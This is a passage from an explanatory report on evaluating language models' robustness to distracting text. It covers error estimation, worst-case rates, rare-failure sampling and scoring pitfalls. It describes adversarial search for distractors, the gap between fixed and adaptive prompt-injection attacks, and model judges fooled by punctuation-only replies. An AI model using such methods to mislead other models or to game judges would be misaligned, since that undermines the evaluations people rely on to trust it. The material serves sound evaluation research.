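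The interval also depends on the 1,000 items being independent. Suppose they are ten versions each of 100 questions, and results for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the margin of error grows from 1.6 points to 3.8, and the 3-point fall could be due to chance. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions when estimating the error, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

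Developers should repeat the test after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 4 12B with the version trained to follow instructions. Accuracy without made-up words rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, and adding them lowered the average by no more than half a point in either version. But the loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points, which a developer who tracked only averages would have missed.

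### Average and worst-case results

A test with many distracting strings can report the average damage or the damage from the worst string for each item. If each of 20 strings has an independent 2% chance of breaking an item, the chance that at least one does is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The same model therefore has a failure rate of 2% by one measure and 33% by the other. The first is more useful if each input contains one randomly chosen stray string, and the second if the same task will run many times with different stray text and a single failure would be serious. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to forecast the chance that at least one of many queries will be dangerous.

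A worst-case rate, the share of items that at least one string breaks, should be reported with the number of strings tested. If each string breaks 2% of items independently, the worst-case rate is 33% with 20 strings and 87% with 100. The rate also depends on how much the strings overlap in the items they break. With 20 strings, it would be only 2% if they all broke the same items and 40% if no two broke the same item. The real rate is probably in between, since when Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of irrelevant text on MMLU-Pro, the changes they caused in individual questions had an average correlation of 0.37.

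Chance inflates worst-case results too. A model that answers an item correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 20 clean runs. The fair comparison for the worst of 20 distracted runs is therefore the worst of 20 clean ones. Similarly, which items look worst in a noisy test depends partly on chance. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in an extra analysis by using one set of answers to pick the worst-hit questions and another to measure the loss.

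Items that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the changes that made-up words caused had an average correlation of zero between models. But when Huang and colleagues searched for distracting text aimed at particular questions, about 82% of the questions were breakable either for both models in a pair or for neither. Targeted text probably exploits something about the question, such as a tempting wrong answer, while made-up words affect whatever a particular model is unsure of.

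### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Testing a model on a fixed list of distracting strings measures its reliability if the strings resemble the stray text it will receive in use. The test is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can search for effective strings that aren't on the list.

Huang and colleagues' experiment shows how much searching adds. One language model wrote distracting additions meant to lead a second model towards a wrong answer. A program tested each addition several times and had the first model build on those that did the most damage. It rejected additions that changed the question's meaning or made it too long. The table shows average accuracy across seven models, all from 2024:

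| Version of the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% |
| Longer wording, same meaning | 75.7% |
| Distractor written in one attempt | 77.4% |
| Distractor found by search | 32.3% |

The last figure exaggerates the effect on ordinary questions because the program kept only the questions where it succeeded. In a separate test on randomly chosen questions, the search succeeded on 59%, still far more than with a single attempt.

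Defences against prompt injection show the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attacks on each of several defences for Qwen3-4B. On average, these succeeded 21.7% of the time when they came from a fixed set and 41.8% when they were adapted to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that security tests should use attackers who know the defence and put substantial resources into beating it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves adversarial probing out of its guide to automated evaluations.

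### Estimating rare failures

Even a test of 1,000 items would miss a failure rate of 0.3% about 5% of the time, and measuring much lower rates directly takes enormous samples. For a failure rate *p* and a standard error *ε*, Kim and colleagues give the number of runs as:

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

So measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs.

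Real conversations give the best evidence of how often a failure will happen in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, cut them off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They studied misbehaviour in general, but the method should suit distraction because real conversations contain stray text. The method also avoids making the test obvious. A detector model classed at least 98.9% of the runs from each ordinary evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

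The method is limited as a test of distraction because Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, where much irrelevant text would be. Even very large samples would also usually miss the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear in a sample of 1 million only about 10% of the time.

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by looking where failures were likely. In one arithmetic template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Their program learns which values cause trouble, tests those more often, and then corrects for having done so:

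$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}{n}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{normal probability of the problem}}{\text{its probability in the test}}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number that failed, and each failure has its own weight *w*. If a kind of problem normally makes up 10% of all problems but makes up 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as a fifth of a failure. This method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, though the saving was much smaller where failures were more spread out. A distraction test could use it with blanks for the type, length and position of the added text.

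Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often nonsense input makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive reply. Their method, RareTrap, turns 200 random numbers into 40 points in the embedding space of a small model and replaces each point with the nearest token. The result is usually a string of characters from several scripts with no clear request. For long replies, the search works as follows:

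1. The program sends 1,000 strings to the model under test and records the length of each reply.
2. It keeps the 100 strings with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets a threshold.
3. It slightly changes the random numbers behind those strings to make new ones, and accepts a change only if the reply still reaches the threshold. This gives another set of 1,000.
4. It repeats the last two steps until enough replies reach the target length, usually 20,000 tokens.

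Each threshold keeps a tenth of the strings, so the estimated probability after *k* thresholds is:

$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{k} \times \frac{\text{replies in the last set that reach the target}}{1000}$$

For GPT-5.4, the first threshold was 3,706 tokens, and about 131 of the next 1,000 replies reached 20,000, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.131, or 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the program needed three thresholds and 3,700 runs to estimate a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would have found only about one such reply.

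These two figures are a poor basis for comparing the companies, because a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial strings sent to Claude and GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting. The figures also aren't failure rates in normal use. Changing the small model that supplies the tokens changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The strings were sent without a task, so the results cover only how a model responds to unreadable text by itself. To measure distraction, a tester would need to attach the strings to ordinary tasks and compare the results with runs of the same tasks without them.

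The replies themselves are useful evidence of what can go wrong. Given one unreadable string, Qwen3.5-9B soon drafted a good reply, which said that it could not understand the text and asked the user to send it again. It labelled this reply final, then revised it to be more concise, then to add "How can I help?", and labelled it final again. It kept rewriting the reply until it reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens.

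In another case, a Nemotron model wrote more than 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning and then gave a short, good answer. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed the problem, so testers should also record how long each reply was and whether the model finished it.

### When the scoring is wrong

Rigid scoring can make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with 12 differently worded prompts. On a science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the prompts when a program picked the answer option that the model gave the highest probability. The standard deviation was 0.005 when another language model judged the written replies. But on a mathematics test, rule-based scoring that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as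 stable as the judge's.

Distractors can cause the same problem by changing how a model phrases its answer. If 15 of the 50 broken answers in the worked example were correct but in a format the scorer didn't recognise, the true fall in accuracy would be 1.5 points, half the measured fall.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely a product of poor scoring. This conclusion seems right for average accuracy but too strong for individual questions. When people checked the answers, only 73% of the questions had answers that were consistently right or wrong across all 12 prompts.

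Model judges also make mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked replies containing only punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Judges can also be distracted. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge used a source document to find errors in answers, and adding 2 to 10 irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When a judge only has to decide whether an answer is right, the tester should show it the original question, the correct answer and the reply, but not the distractor. People should also check a sample of the judge's decisions from both the clean and the distracted runs, because if it makes more mistakes in one than in the other, the difference will look like an effect of the distractor.

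A model that saw the test questions in training may answer them from memory. The test then overstates how much a distractor disrupts reasoning if the distractor stops the model from recognising a memorised question, and understates it if the model recites the answer anyway.

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that searching the training data for copies of the test questions can miss paraphrases that still raise scores. *LogitTrace* (2025) warns that rewording or translating a question may not remove the advantage a model gains from having seen it in training. New questions written from templates are a better safeguard, although a model may still have learned the template.

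Finally, the added text may change the correct answer to some items. Su and colleagues checked the scoring criteria for every DistractionIF case by hand and corrected about 2% of them. If the added text changed the correct answer to 20 of the 1,000 items in the worked example, and the model answered all 20 correctly both times, a scorer using the old answers would count them as changing from right to wrong. Excluding them leaves 980 items, of which 30 change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by about 1 point, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so the test no longer shows that the distractor did any harm.

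Testers should look for faulty test items before running any models. If they check only the wrong answers afterwards, they will remove faulty items that lower the model's score and leave in those that raise it.
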